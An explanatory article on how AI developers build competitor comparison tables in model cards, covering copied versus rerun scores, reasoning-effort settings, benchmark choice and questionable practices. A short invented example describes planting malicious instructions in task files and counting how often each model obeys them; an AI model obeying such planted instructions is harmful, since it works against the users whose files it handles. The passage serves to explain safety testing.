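# Comparisons with competitors in AI model cards, and how to audit them

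## What is a model card, and why does it compare a model with its rivals?

A model card is a document in which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model describes the model's purpose, test results, and known limits and risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers publish one when they release a model, and several of them call it a "system card". The card or the accompanying launch post often includes a table comparing the new model's scores with those of competitors' models. The new model's developer draws up the table and chooses which competitors and tests to include. It runs many of the tests itself and takes the remaining figures from other people's publications. Customers use the table to pick a model, and journalists use it to report who is ahead.

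### From two pages to three hundred

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Most of the group worked at Google, and they were concerned that commercial face-analysis software made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, while buyers could learn very little about such failures from the documentation. They proposed a record of one or two pages that would state the model's intended uses and the uses it was unfit for, describe the test data, and break the results down by groups of people (by age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of these). The electronics industry already issued similar datasheets for its components.

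The proposal included two sample cards. The first, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, broke down the results by group, which revealed a fault that an average would have hidden. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong far more often than for other groups. The second, for a program that scores the toxicity of online comments, compared version 1 with version 5, and the early version did badly on terms such as "gay" and "lesbian". So model cards contained comparisons from the start, but the second card's was with the developer's own older product.

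Mitchell and colleagues expected that once every developer filled in the same kind of card, a buyer could compare models by reading their cards side by side. Their template has no slot for competitors' results. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results. They suggested third-party audits as a complement.

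The format spread anyway. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards and found that they moderately affected how often people downloaded the models, which gives developers a practical reason to write them.

Cards for the most capable ("frontier") models then generally grew longer, but some stayed short. Google's 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology found its information on safety tests "meager". Google promised to publish a fuller technical report later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) has five pages and refers readers to a related model's card for much of the detail. This fits the company's *Model cards* page, which describes its cards as "simple, structured overviews". xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has eight pages. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)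 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, has more than 300 pages. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index, lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words.

The contents have changed as much as the length. The 2018 proposal centred on results for different groups of people. In Anthropic's June 2026 card, the section on bias is about five pages long, while the assessment of alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends) runs to well over a hundred and the capability tests to more than fifty. New cards also come out often; the Free Systems index lists seven Anthropic models between April and September 2026. Few customers will read all that, which is probably one reason the comparison table has so much influence.

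### Better than what?

A developer can compare a new model with its previous model, competitors' models, or a fixed level of risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a short card from July, makes all three comparisons, and they give rather different impressions of the model.

The model looks like a steady improvement on its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its score rose from 55.1% to 58.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, and from 77.3% to 91.8% on a test of retrieving details from long texts. Its results against competitors are mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 all scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro, at 62.7% to 64.7%, but the best of them scored only 81.4% on the retrieval test.

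On content safety, the card compares the model only with Gemini 3.5 Flash, not with competitors. It reports, for example, a drop of 1.35 percentage points on an automated test of text against safety policies, where lower is better. Google DeepMind gives the change but not the rates themselves, so a reader cannot tell whether the rate fell from 3% or from 30%. Some of the reported changes are for the worse. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the result on the multilingual version of this test was 5.4 points worse than Gemini 3.7 Flash's.

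Developers advise against chaining such changes together from card to card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which measures safety mainly against the company's own GPT-5.6 Sol, warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because the policies, graders and datasets change over time. Even a comparison with a developer's own older model is therefore valid only if someone reruns that model on the current tests.

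Whether a model crosses a fixed threshold doesn't depend on how it compares with other models, so a model that trails its competitors can still cross one. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is for a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Its higher threshold, CB-2, is for a model that could stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Developers use judgments like these to decide which safeguards to put in place before release.

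In practice, developers rely partly on the other comparisons to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.6 Flash below its Critical Capability Levels largely by arguing that the model was no more capable in the relevant fields than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had stayed below them. It reported additional tests only for cyberattacks. xAI made a similar argument by comparing its model with competitors' models. It wrote that Grok 4.20 "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities" on a hacking benchmark, and so it did not believe the model substantially increased the risk. The card gives that benchmark's scores for Grok 4 (43%) and Grok 4.20 (53%) but none for the models that make up the frontier. The argument also holds only if the risk from models already on the market is acceptable, which a comparison cannot establish.

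### A small example: Heron and Kestrel

An invented example makes the vocabulary of these tables easier to learn. A developer called Northgate is about to release a model, Heron, and wants to show that it repairs software better than Kestrel, a model from its competitor Southmoor.

Northgate uses a benchmark called Mend. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Mend has 100 faulty programs, and a model earns a point for each program that passes a series of automatic checks after the repair. The score depends on the repaired program, not on what the model reports about it. Anthropic's engineers explain this distinction with the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

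Heron repairs 62 of the 100 programs. For Kestrel, Northgate copies the 58% that Southmoor published when it launched the model. Readers will judge Heron against Kestrel and the 58% attributed to it, which together are called the baseline.

A language model alone produces only text. To let Heron open files and run programs, Northgate needs a harness, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools, time limits and retries during a test and records what happens. Southmoor used its own harness. The two companies may also have used different operating points, the test settings that determine how much reasoning effort the model uses, how many attempts it gets, which tools it has, and how many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) it may use. Northgate ran Heron at the highest effort, and Southmoor never stated the effort level for Kestrel. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a real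 benchmark of command-line work, Anthropic's engineers found that scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous computing resources, which is more than Heron's 4-point lead.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, or 76% for p = 0.3 and four attempts. Retries don't help on tasks the model can never solve, so the gain from them depends on how difficulty is spread across the benchmark. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports one-attempt and four-attempt scores on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 55.9% to 68.7%, and GPT-6 Astra from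 88.0% to 99.2%. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, four independent attempts would have raised its score to about 96%.

Heron scores 75% on Mend when allowed four attempts, and Kestrel scores 73%. If Northgate printed Heron's 75% beside Kestrel's 58%, Heron's lead would grow from 4 points to 17 even though neither model had changed.

Finally, Mend has 50 more tasks that are private. Developers cannot train on this held-out test set because they never see it. Heron solves 27 of these tasks and Kestrel solves 28. A one-task difference is not meaningful, but Heron has lost its lead, and a careful reader would want to know why.

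| Test | Heron | Kestrel | Who produced Kestrel's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mend, one attempt (pass@1) | 62% | 58% | Southmoor |
| Mend, four attempts (pass@4) | 75% | 73% | Southmoor |
| Held-out tasks, one attempt | 54% | 56% | The makers of Mend |
| Hidden-instruction attacks that succeed, one attempt | 8% | 12% | Northgate |

For the last row, Northgate planted malicious instructions in the files of 100 tasks and counted how often each model obeyed them. The result supports a safety claim, "Heron falls for attacks less often", rather than a capability claim such as "Heron solves more tasks". Solving a task is proof that a model can do it, but a failed attack shows only that this attacker failed, and a more skilful one might have succeeded. This is one reason safety comparisons between rivals are so hard to judge.

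Launch posts mix capability results with safety results. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra list many capability scores and, below them, a 2.4% failure rate on an internal test of safe computer use, against 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Some results belong to both categories. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI presents that score as an achievement at the top of the post and, further down, as part of the case for stronger safeguards.

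### Who relies on the tables, and who fills them in

Mitchell and colleagues listed software developers, organisations choosing a product, policymakers and people affected by a model among the readers of a card, and Google's *Model Cards* page names companies, regulators and end users. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), the safety researcher Lawrence Chan wrote that people take the numbers in launch announcements seriously and use them to decide which company is ahead and often which model to use, and that the technology press adds to the excitement. Investors can see the comparisons second-hand. The day after OpenAI published the Astra card, the market analyst Nick Patience (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that the model topped most of OpenAI's own comparisons with Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Patience clearly attributed the comparisons to OpenAI and also reported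 that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Regulators have an interest too, now that California and the European Union have rules for such models.

All these readers depend on the developer, which has the best access to the new model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. It had snapshots from different stages of training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, neither of which an ordinary customer can get. For other developers' models, it generally took the figures from their own publications or from public leaderboards, and ran the tests itself only in some cases.

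A developer has inside knowledge of its own model but mostly outside knowledge of its competitors' models, and that difference alone can unintentionally bias a comparison table. Chan's main example is the launch of Claude 3 Opus in 2024. Anthropic compared its model with the scores that OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, which did better than Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan could find both scores. Chan did not think Anthropic's choice was unreasonable and, from experience, still judged Claude 3 to be the slightly better model. Companies update their models without much notice, and outsiders struggle to keep up.

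The developer is also selling the model. OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but its own tables show Astra scoring 61.2 points on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. OpenAI's claim is stronger than that result supports, though OpenAI did publish the result. Google DeepMind likewise published the coding scores on which Gemini 3.6 Flash came behind all three competitors. A developer that wanted only to flatter its model would have left these results out.

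Competitors' scores are worth printing because a reader can learn very little from a score without a reference point. Astra scored 97.6% on one very hard mathematics benchmark and only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, but the second score was still higher than any listed competitor's: Claude Fable 5.1, the best of them, scored 31.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%. The reference point can also be human performance. xAI compared Grok 4.20 with human test-takers, for instance on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, where the model scored 54% and the humans 22%, though it cautioned that such human scores probably understate what a real specialist can do. But a customer choosing between products most needs a comparison with other products, and that comparison goes out of date quickly. In the table that Anthropic published for *Claude Fable 5.2* in November 2026,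 Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench is below the new model's 51.4%, and both are below the 53.9% of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

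## Which rivals, which tests and whose numbers go into a comparison table?

Most comparison tables mix the developer's own results with copied ones, so two scores in the same row may come from different companies. Those companies may have used different software, settings or versions of the test. The choice of competitors and benchmarks can also change which of two models ranks higher.

### How Google and Meta fill in their tables

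Google publishes methods documents alongside its model cards. The one for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), says that Google by default reports the scores other developers published for their own models, at the highest reasoning setting available, but it lists many exceptions. Scores on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, come from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, and those on Finance Agent v2 come from the testing firm Vals AI. Google itself ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but not Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on a test of reading scientific charts, and did the reverse on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images. It ran every model itself only on MRCR v2, its own test of retrieving details from long texts.

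GPT-5.5's column in that table therefore mixes figures from OpenAI, a leaderboard and Google. Google discloses this on a separate methods page, not in Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which only links to that page.

Meta's stated rule is more generous to competitors. In its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, which covers the first model in the Muse Spark series, Meta promises to use "the most favorable result" from a competitor's self-reported score and its own rerun. The exceptions are coding tests and agentic tests, in which a model works through a long task with tools. For those, Meta used the self-reported scores and ran a competitor's model only when no such score existed. It warned that it might not have tuned its setup for other companies' models, so its reruns might understate those models' abilities.

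Meta seems to have followed this principle for Muse Spark 1.3, which it released on September 2, 2026. According to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), an article on a digital agency's blog, Meta drew on its own runs, official leaderboards and developers' self-reported results, and chose the highest comparable score. If Meta always does that, its errors should tend to favour the competitor. But someone still has to decide which scores are comparable, and the computer-use results below show that this decision can matter a lot.

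### Four launches in one week

In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each released a model and reported its score on DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of 113 long software engineering tasks. The developers' own figures were 67.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Marie (2026), in the AI newsletter issue *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, pointed out that nobody had run the four models in a single controlled experiment, even though the scores look like entries on a leaderboard.

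Anthropic reported Fable 5.1's 67.4% on DeepSWE in a short passage of a very long model card, as an average over five trials and without any competitor's score. The summary table that opens the capabilities chapter has no DeepSWE row. Anthropic added that the benchmark's hidden tests often fit only one reference solution and had failed some of Fable 5.1's programs that were equally valid or more rigorous. That may well be true, but the older Claude Opus 5 scored about 74% on the same benchmark.

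In Google's launch table, which the software company Vellum transcribed, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.7% on DeepSWE, compared with 74.0% for Opus 5 and 72.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* claims that the model "outperforms most larger frontier models" on this test. The scores fit that claim, but the lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is a single percentage point.

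The 75.4% comes from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, a product page that also lists 74.0% for Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This row is a better comparison than most because Meta took the competitors' scores from Datacurve's public leaderboard, which tests every model in the same simple harness, and Tenten reports that Meta used that harness too. But Meta didn't give a margin of uncertainty for its own score, as the leaderboard does for each of its scores. As of September 4, the leaderboard had no entry for Muse Spark 1.3. Meta had also tested the model at its "max" reasoning setting, which customers could not yet use, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

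OpenAI published last, and its table puts Astra first on DeepSWE with 74.1%, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8% and Opus 5 at 73.7%. The table has no column for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which would have taken first place. OpenAI may have had little time to add Muse Spark, but it did include Gemini, which came out the same week.

Small discrepancies can help trace where a number came from. Meta printed 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Google and OpenAI printed 72.7%. The leaderboard showed a rounded 73%, so Meta probably copied that and added a decimal place. Opus 5 is just ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's table but just behind it in OpenAI's. Marie used the same kind of clue to show that OpenAI had copied whole blocks of figures. For example, OpenAI's table has 65.0%, 63.8% and 63.6% for three Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and Anthropic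 had published exactly those scores.

The scores in a single row can come from several sources. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 command-line tasks from scientific research, OpenAI lists Fable 5.1 at 52.6%, Opus 5 at 30.0% and Fable 5 at 21.4%. Anthropic's own results for the three models were 52.6%, 29.0% and 24.7%, and its card also quotes the public leaderboard's scores of 30.0% for Opus 5 and 21.4% for Fable 5. So OpenAI apparently took one Claude score from Anthropic and two from the leaderboard, then added its own result for Astra, 64.6%. Anthropic averaged ten trials per task for Fable 5.1, while the leaderboard scores are based on three. The difference probably doesn't matter here because Astra's lead is large, but a reader couldn't tell from the row that the sources and trial counts differ.

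### One model, several scores

Claude Opus 5 appears in all the companies' tables, so readers can use its scores to check them. If the companies were all measuring the same thing, its score on a given benchmark would hardly change between tables.

| Score for Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 75.4% | 68.3% | 70.2% (offline tasks only) |
| AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% | 26.9% |
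| HealthBench Professional | 59.8% | – | 56.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 52.3% | – | 52.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | – | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating points) | 1824 | 1824 | – |

The companies' figures agree most closely where an outside organisation has tested the models and published the results. Artificial Analysis does this for GDPval-AA, and Anthropic and Meta report the same GDPval-AA score for Opus 5 and scores one point apart for GPT-5.6 Sol.

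OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, is the clearest case of different tests sharing a name. OpenAI says in a footnote that Anthropic's card used "modified tasks and modified grading". OpenAI's own table uses only the tasks that work without internet access, and the benchmark's makers reproduced the table's Claude score under official settings. According to Marie, Google copied Anthropic's 75.4% into the table for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Google ran Gemini on the official version, the comparison may have been unfair to Gemini.

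Meta did not use the 75.4%, even though it was the highest published score. It may have judged that the modified test was not comparable, which would be a good reason, but the decision affected which model came out ahead. OSWorld 2.0 also has a stricter score, which counts only fully completed tasks. On that measure, Meta lists Muse Spark 1.3 at 32.0% and Opus 5 at 31.4%. Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 is 39.6%, which would have put Muse Spark 1.3 behind by 7.6 points.

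The gap on AutomationBench, the test of business workflows, is too big to be noise. Opus 5 scores 50.3% in Meta's table and 26.9% in Anthropic's and OpenAI's. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 46.7% in Meta's table, 19.6% in Anthropic's and 18.1% in OpenAI's. Since both models score so much higher in Meta's table, Meta must have used different tasks, different scoring or a very different setup. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, labels its AutomationBench scores "Private set" and gives results between 10.7% and 30.4%. One possible explanation is therefore that Meta used the public tasks, but this is a guess, because Meta's page labels the test only "AutomationBench".

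A customer who combined the two tables would think Muse Spark 1.3 was better than Astra at these tasks, when Astra is probably better. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 49.6% in Meta's table and Astra scored 41.4% in OpenAI's. But GPT-5.6 Sol is in both tables, and Muse Spark 1.3 beat it by 2.9 points while Astra beat it by 23.3.

Published tables can also change. When Vellum copied OpenAI's row for Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5 was listed at 42.0%, Anthropic's own result. OpenAI's page later listed it at 44.5%, the public leaderboard's figure, and Astra's score had risen from 57.7% to 57.9%. The corrections are minor, and the leaderboard may be the better source, but anyone who quotes a comparison table should record the date they read it.

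### Choosing the competitors

A developer can easily make a new model look good by comparing it with old ones. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, it announced that the model beat older versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on some tests. Fortune (2026) noted that Meta had not compared it with those companies' most recent releases, and that the model still trailed them on one coding leaderboard.

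Leaving out a rival doesn't always help the developer. Meta's table for Muse Spark 1.3 compares it with only GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. It omits Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released just a day earlier, so Meta had hardly any time to add it. Fable 5.1's score of 67.4% on DeepSWE would have made Meta's model look even better. Opus 5 was also a strong rival to include, since it scored higher than Fable 5 on OSWorld 2.0 and GDPval-AA in Anthropic's own table.

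Developers also have to decide which tier of a competitor's range to use. In the August card, Google DeepMind compares Gemini 3.7 Flash with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Muse Spark 1.2 rather than with the most capable models. It puts the prices at the top of the table: $0.75 per million input tokens for Gemini, against $1.25 to $2.00 for the others. This seems fair, because customers who want a cheap model will look at other cheap models. (Gemini's price is an introductory one, which will double in January 2027.)

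Even among cheap models, the choice of opponent can decide the result. When Gemini 3.6 Flash took a big lead on long-text retrieval in July, the OpenAI model in the table was GPT-5.6 Luna. The August card instead lists GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored 93.5%, 1.7 points higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash had in July.

The match in OpenAI's table for Astra is less natural. The only Google model in the table is Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, more than thirteen times as much as Flash. A reader could easily mistake the Gemini column for the best Google can do at any price, but Google presents Flash as a cheap model that often approaches the performance of more expensive ones.

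A ranking can also depend on which version of a rival's model is used. Only vetted customers can directly use Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI used the Fable score, so Astra leads with 57.9%, but it would have come second to Mythos 5.1. OpenAI can reasonably defend this choice because most customers can't buy Mythos 5.1. Yet on two other tests, which involve locating items on a screen and exploiting software flaws, it reported Mythos scores in the Fable columns and disclosed this in a footnote. That was generous to Anthropic, but it means the Fable columns mix results from two products.

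Empty cells also affect a comparison, because a model with no score can't win a row. Muse Spark 1.2 has a column in Google DeepMind's August table but has scores in only 6 of the 20 performance rows. It came first on GDPval-AA, one of those six. Copying scores from other sources naturally leaves blanks. If Meta hasn't published a score and no leaderboard has one, Google must either test the model itself or leave the cell empty. Sometimes the developer has a better reason for omitting a score. OpenAI left the Fable models out of three life-science tests because the models refused most of the questions.

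### Choosing the tests

Anthropic's summary table and OpenAI's launch table both cover software engineering, but they use partly different benchmarks. Anthropic lists SWE-bench Pro, on which Fable 5.1 scores 81.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 64.6%. OpenAI leaves that test out and lists DeepSWE, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scores 72.7% and Fable 5.1 scores 67.4%. Anthropic's summary doesn't include DeepSWE. Each company's choice favours its own model, so someone who read only one table would get the wrong impression of how close the two models are.

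Neither omission proves that a company hid a bad result. Anthropic reported its DeepSWE score elsewhere in the card, and its summary table includes several rows on which Fable 5.1 does worse than an older Claude model. OpenAI may simply prefer the newer benchmark. Developers need to retire tests as models approach the maximum score or as people find mistakes in the questions. But outsiders can't tell a legitimate replacement from a convenient one.

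Google's cards have a similar ambiguity. Gemini 3.6 Flash trailed its competitors on SWE-Bench Pro in July, and the August card for Gemini 3.7 Flash has no row for that test. The August card includes FrontierCode, on which the new model came first. But it also includes DeepSWE and two versions of Terminal-Bench, on all of which GPT-5.6 Terra beat the new model, so Google was not dropping every test it lost.

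The version of a test can matter as much as the test, so a headline that a model "leads on Terminal-Bench" means little without the version number. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Meta lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8% and Opus 5 at 86.7%. On version 4.0, which is much harder, Opus 5 leads by 52.3% to 37.3%. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first in Google's table on version 2.1, according to Vellum, but scored only 19.1% on version 4.0. Differences in harnesses may explain some of these changes, but the tasks changed too, and version 4.0 emphasises scientific and advanced engineering problems.

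Some developers also change the tests themselves. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in CritPt, a physics benchmark, and reported results on the corrected version, using an older Claude model as the grader. It dropped 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, which asks models to rebuild programs, because the original programs failed too many of their own tests. On DRACO, a test of research reports, it replaced the judge, a Google model that was no longer available, with one of its own models. The benchmark's makers had found that changing the judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, though the models' ranking stayed the same. Anthropic had a good reason for each change and disclosed them all, but the resulting scores aren't comparable with anyone else's, and outsiders can't repeat the physics test without the corrected questions.

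### When the developer owns the test

A developer that builds a benchmark decides what counts as success, and it tends to test the abilities it is trying to improve. It may also have trained its model on similar tasks. This is a conflict of interest even if the developer acts in good faith.

Eight of the 40 rows in OpenAI's tables for Astra are labelled "internal". They cover design, data science, database migration, medicinal chemistry and several kinds of safety. Astra has the best score in all eight. The five rows in which it loses to a competitor all come from tests that outsiders built or run, including Humanity's Last Exam and Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. This is weak evidence of bias, because Astra also wins most of the outside tests, and four of the eight internal rows have no competitor's score. But an internal test that nobody else can inspect shouldn't count for much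 in a comparison between companies.

Companies don't always win on tests they created. Meta reports that Muse Spark 1.3 scored 57.8 on Meta's internal instruction-following test, behind Opus 5 at 59.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5. Anthropic's models lead OpenAI's on GDPval-AA, which grew out of an OpenAI benchmark, but Artificial Analysis runs that test, so OpenAI doesn't control the scoring.

When a benchmark's owner controls the scoring, it can change how competitors rank, as OpenAI did with HealthBench Professional, another of its benchmarks. Anthropic reported 62.1% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI reran the model with what it describes as the intended procedure, using one of its own models as the grader and adjusting for answer length, and got 58.1%. The rerun also lowered the scores of the other two Claude models in the table, by 2.4 and 3.4 points. With OpenAI's figure, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 60.5%, ranks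 above Fable 5.1 instead of below it. OpenAI probably knows better than anyone how its benchmark should work, and applying one procedure to every model is good practice, but it also had a commercial interest in the outcome.

Funding can create a similar conflict. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which Astra scored 97.6%, although the research group Epoch AI built and runs it.

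### Questionable practices and private tests

Researchers who study evaluation have borrowed the term "questionable research practices" from psychology to describe choices that inflate a result but fall short of fraud. In AI, most of these practices fall into three groups. Contamination occurs when the test questions influence the model's development in any way. Cherry-picking includes choosing weak opponents or easy benchmarks, keeping only a favourable subset of the tasks, and trying several harnesses before reporting the best result. It also includes "nerfing", in which testers put less effort into prompting or tuning the competitor's model than their own. Misreporting includes omitting margins of error, not disclosing unfavourable tests, and making broad claims about reasoning from a narrow test.

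Many of these practices can be accidental. A team that has spent months with its own model will write better prompts for it without meaning to disadvantage anyone. Other practices are harder to excuse, such as dropping tasks from a benchmark until one's own model wins. The finished table may look the same either way. OpenAI's omission of Muse Spark 1.3 would be cherry-picking if the company left it out because of Meta's score, but innocent if it finished the table before that score was available. Outsiders rarely have the evidence to tell which happened, which is a good reason to judge the comparison rather than the motive.

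The best-known dispute about selection concerned Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place Arena score for its model Llama 4 Maverick. The score belonged to an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation, as Meta noted in small print. When the site's operators tested the downloadable version, it ranked around thirtieth.

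Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site let a few large companies test many variants of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, luck would have somewhat inflated the highest score. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's vote data, which they could use to train models to win more votes.

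The operators disputed these conclusions. They replied that they had publicly described their private testing a year before, that any developer could submit models, and that listing scores for models the public couldn't use made no sense. They also argued that the advantage from picking a lucky variant soon disappears because the site collects new votes after release.

That last argument is good for the long-term ranking but weaker for launch day, when the developer prints the score in its announcement and journalists report it. And a small company may be free to submit 27 variants but unable to afford to build them. Outsiders could at least partly reconstruct the Arena operators' records, but they cannot count the variants and settings that a developer tries in-house. OpenAI's scores are a mild and openly disclosed example of picking the best of several results, since the company notes that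 they are "the maximum at any effort".

### Is it fair to reuse a competitor's own score?

Copying a competitor's published score can be fairer than running the test again. The competitor knows how to get the best out of its own model and has every reason to do so, so its score is usually a demanding target for the new model. Marie, who is otherwise critical of the September tables, sees nothing improper in copying a score as long as the developer names the source and the protocol is the same.

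Reruns can also produce low scores for reasons unrelated to a model's ability. When Meta tested xAI's Grok 4.2 on locating items in screenshots, it suspected that the model was using a different coordinate system from the test's. Meta left the result out rather than publish a misleadingly low score. Anthropic found a similar problem in BenchCAD, a benchmark in which models write code for mechanical parts. The grader rejected some output from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because of how the model had packaged its shapes, even though the geometry was equivalent. Anthropic fixed the grader, and the benchmark's makers adopted the change. A less careful tester would have counted these as failures and reported a bigger lead over the competitor.

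Copying a rival's score from another source is easiest to defend when that source has also tested the developer's own models and got similar results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, while the public leaderboard had 51.8% and 44.5%. Anthropic took GPT-5.6 Sol's 37.3% from that leaderboard, which had tested the model at maximum effort in OpenAI's own harness. The two sources differ by at most 2.5 points on the models they both tested, so Fable 5.1's 18.5-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol can't be due to the copying.

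The same check can be run on any table, and some leads turn out to be too small to rely on. The sources differ by about 7 points on Opus 5's partial-credit score on OSWorld 2.0, so a 5-point lead over a copied score there would mean very little. On DeepSWE they differ by only 0.3 points, but Astra's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash in OpenAI's table is also 0.3 points.

Copying also goes wrong when the score is out of date, as with the year-old GPT-4 results that Anthropic used for the launch of Claude 3, or when it measures something other than ability. According to Vellum, in the launch table for Fable 5.1, Anthropic counted a task as a zero on OSWorld 2.0 whenever the model's safeguards intervened, and did the same for Fable 5 on AutomationBench. A competitor who copies these scores also copies the zeros, which are appropriate for a customer who wants to know how the product will perform but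 would mislead someone who wants to know how capable the underlying model is.

Marie regards the difference in effort as the real problem. The new model may get the latest harness, the highest reasoning setting and a long search for the best configuration, while the competitor is represented by a rounded or lower-effort result from months before. Meta's rule of using the more favourable of two results helps, but for agentic tests, where the setup matters most, Meta ran competitors' models only if they had no published score.

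## How much do the test settings change who wins?

Changing the test settings can shift a model's score by more than the gap between it and its competitors. The effect varies so much between tests that readers can't correct for mismatched settings by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

### Reasoning effort

Most developers let customers choose how long a model reasons before it answers, but the names of these effort levels don't form a common scale. In its first Muse Spark comparison, Meta set every model to the highest effort level available, which was "high" for Gemini, "xhigh" for GPT and "max" for Claude.

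In August 2026 xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, published the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. Most of its charts show Grok at high effort beside competitors at max or xhigh, although Grok has an xhigh level too. This gives the competitors the more generous setting, though one would expect a developer to favor its own model. On four tests the company published Grok's scores at both high and xhigh.

| Test | Grok 4.6, high | Grok 4.6, xhigh |
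|---|---|---|
| EEBench (circuit design) | 53.0% | 60.0% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long software tasks) | 65.9% | 67.0% |
| CursorBench 3.2 (everyday programming) | 69.9% | 70.8% |
| CADBench (3D design) | 87.8% | 88.4% |

On EEBench, the extra effort moved Grok from just behind Claude Fable 5, at 54.2%, to well ahead of it. On the other three tests, Grok gained about a point or less. This variation makes Grok's losses elsewhere hard to interpret. On APEX-Agents, a test of professional office work, Grok at high effort scored 57.5%, behind Fable 5 at 59.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 60.6%. Grok would have finished first if extra effort had helped as much as it did on EEBench, but would still have been third with a gain as small as the one on CADBench.

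Grok's wins are more convincing for the same reason. At high effort, it beat Opus 5 and Fable 5 at max by 2.3 points on OfficeQA Pro, a test of answering questions from office documents, and more effort would probably have widened the lead. SpaceXAI doesn't explain in the card why it used high effort, but it advertises that Grok needs fewer tokens than other leading models, and a lower effort setting suits that message. A blogger at Onyx Digital Intelligence, who had expected a marketing exercise, found that a competitor had the best score on seven of the ten tests in the launch table.

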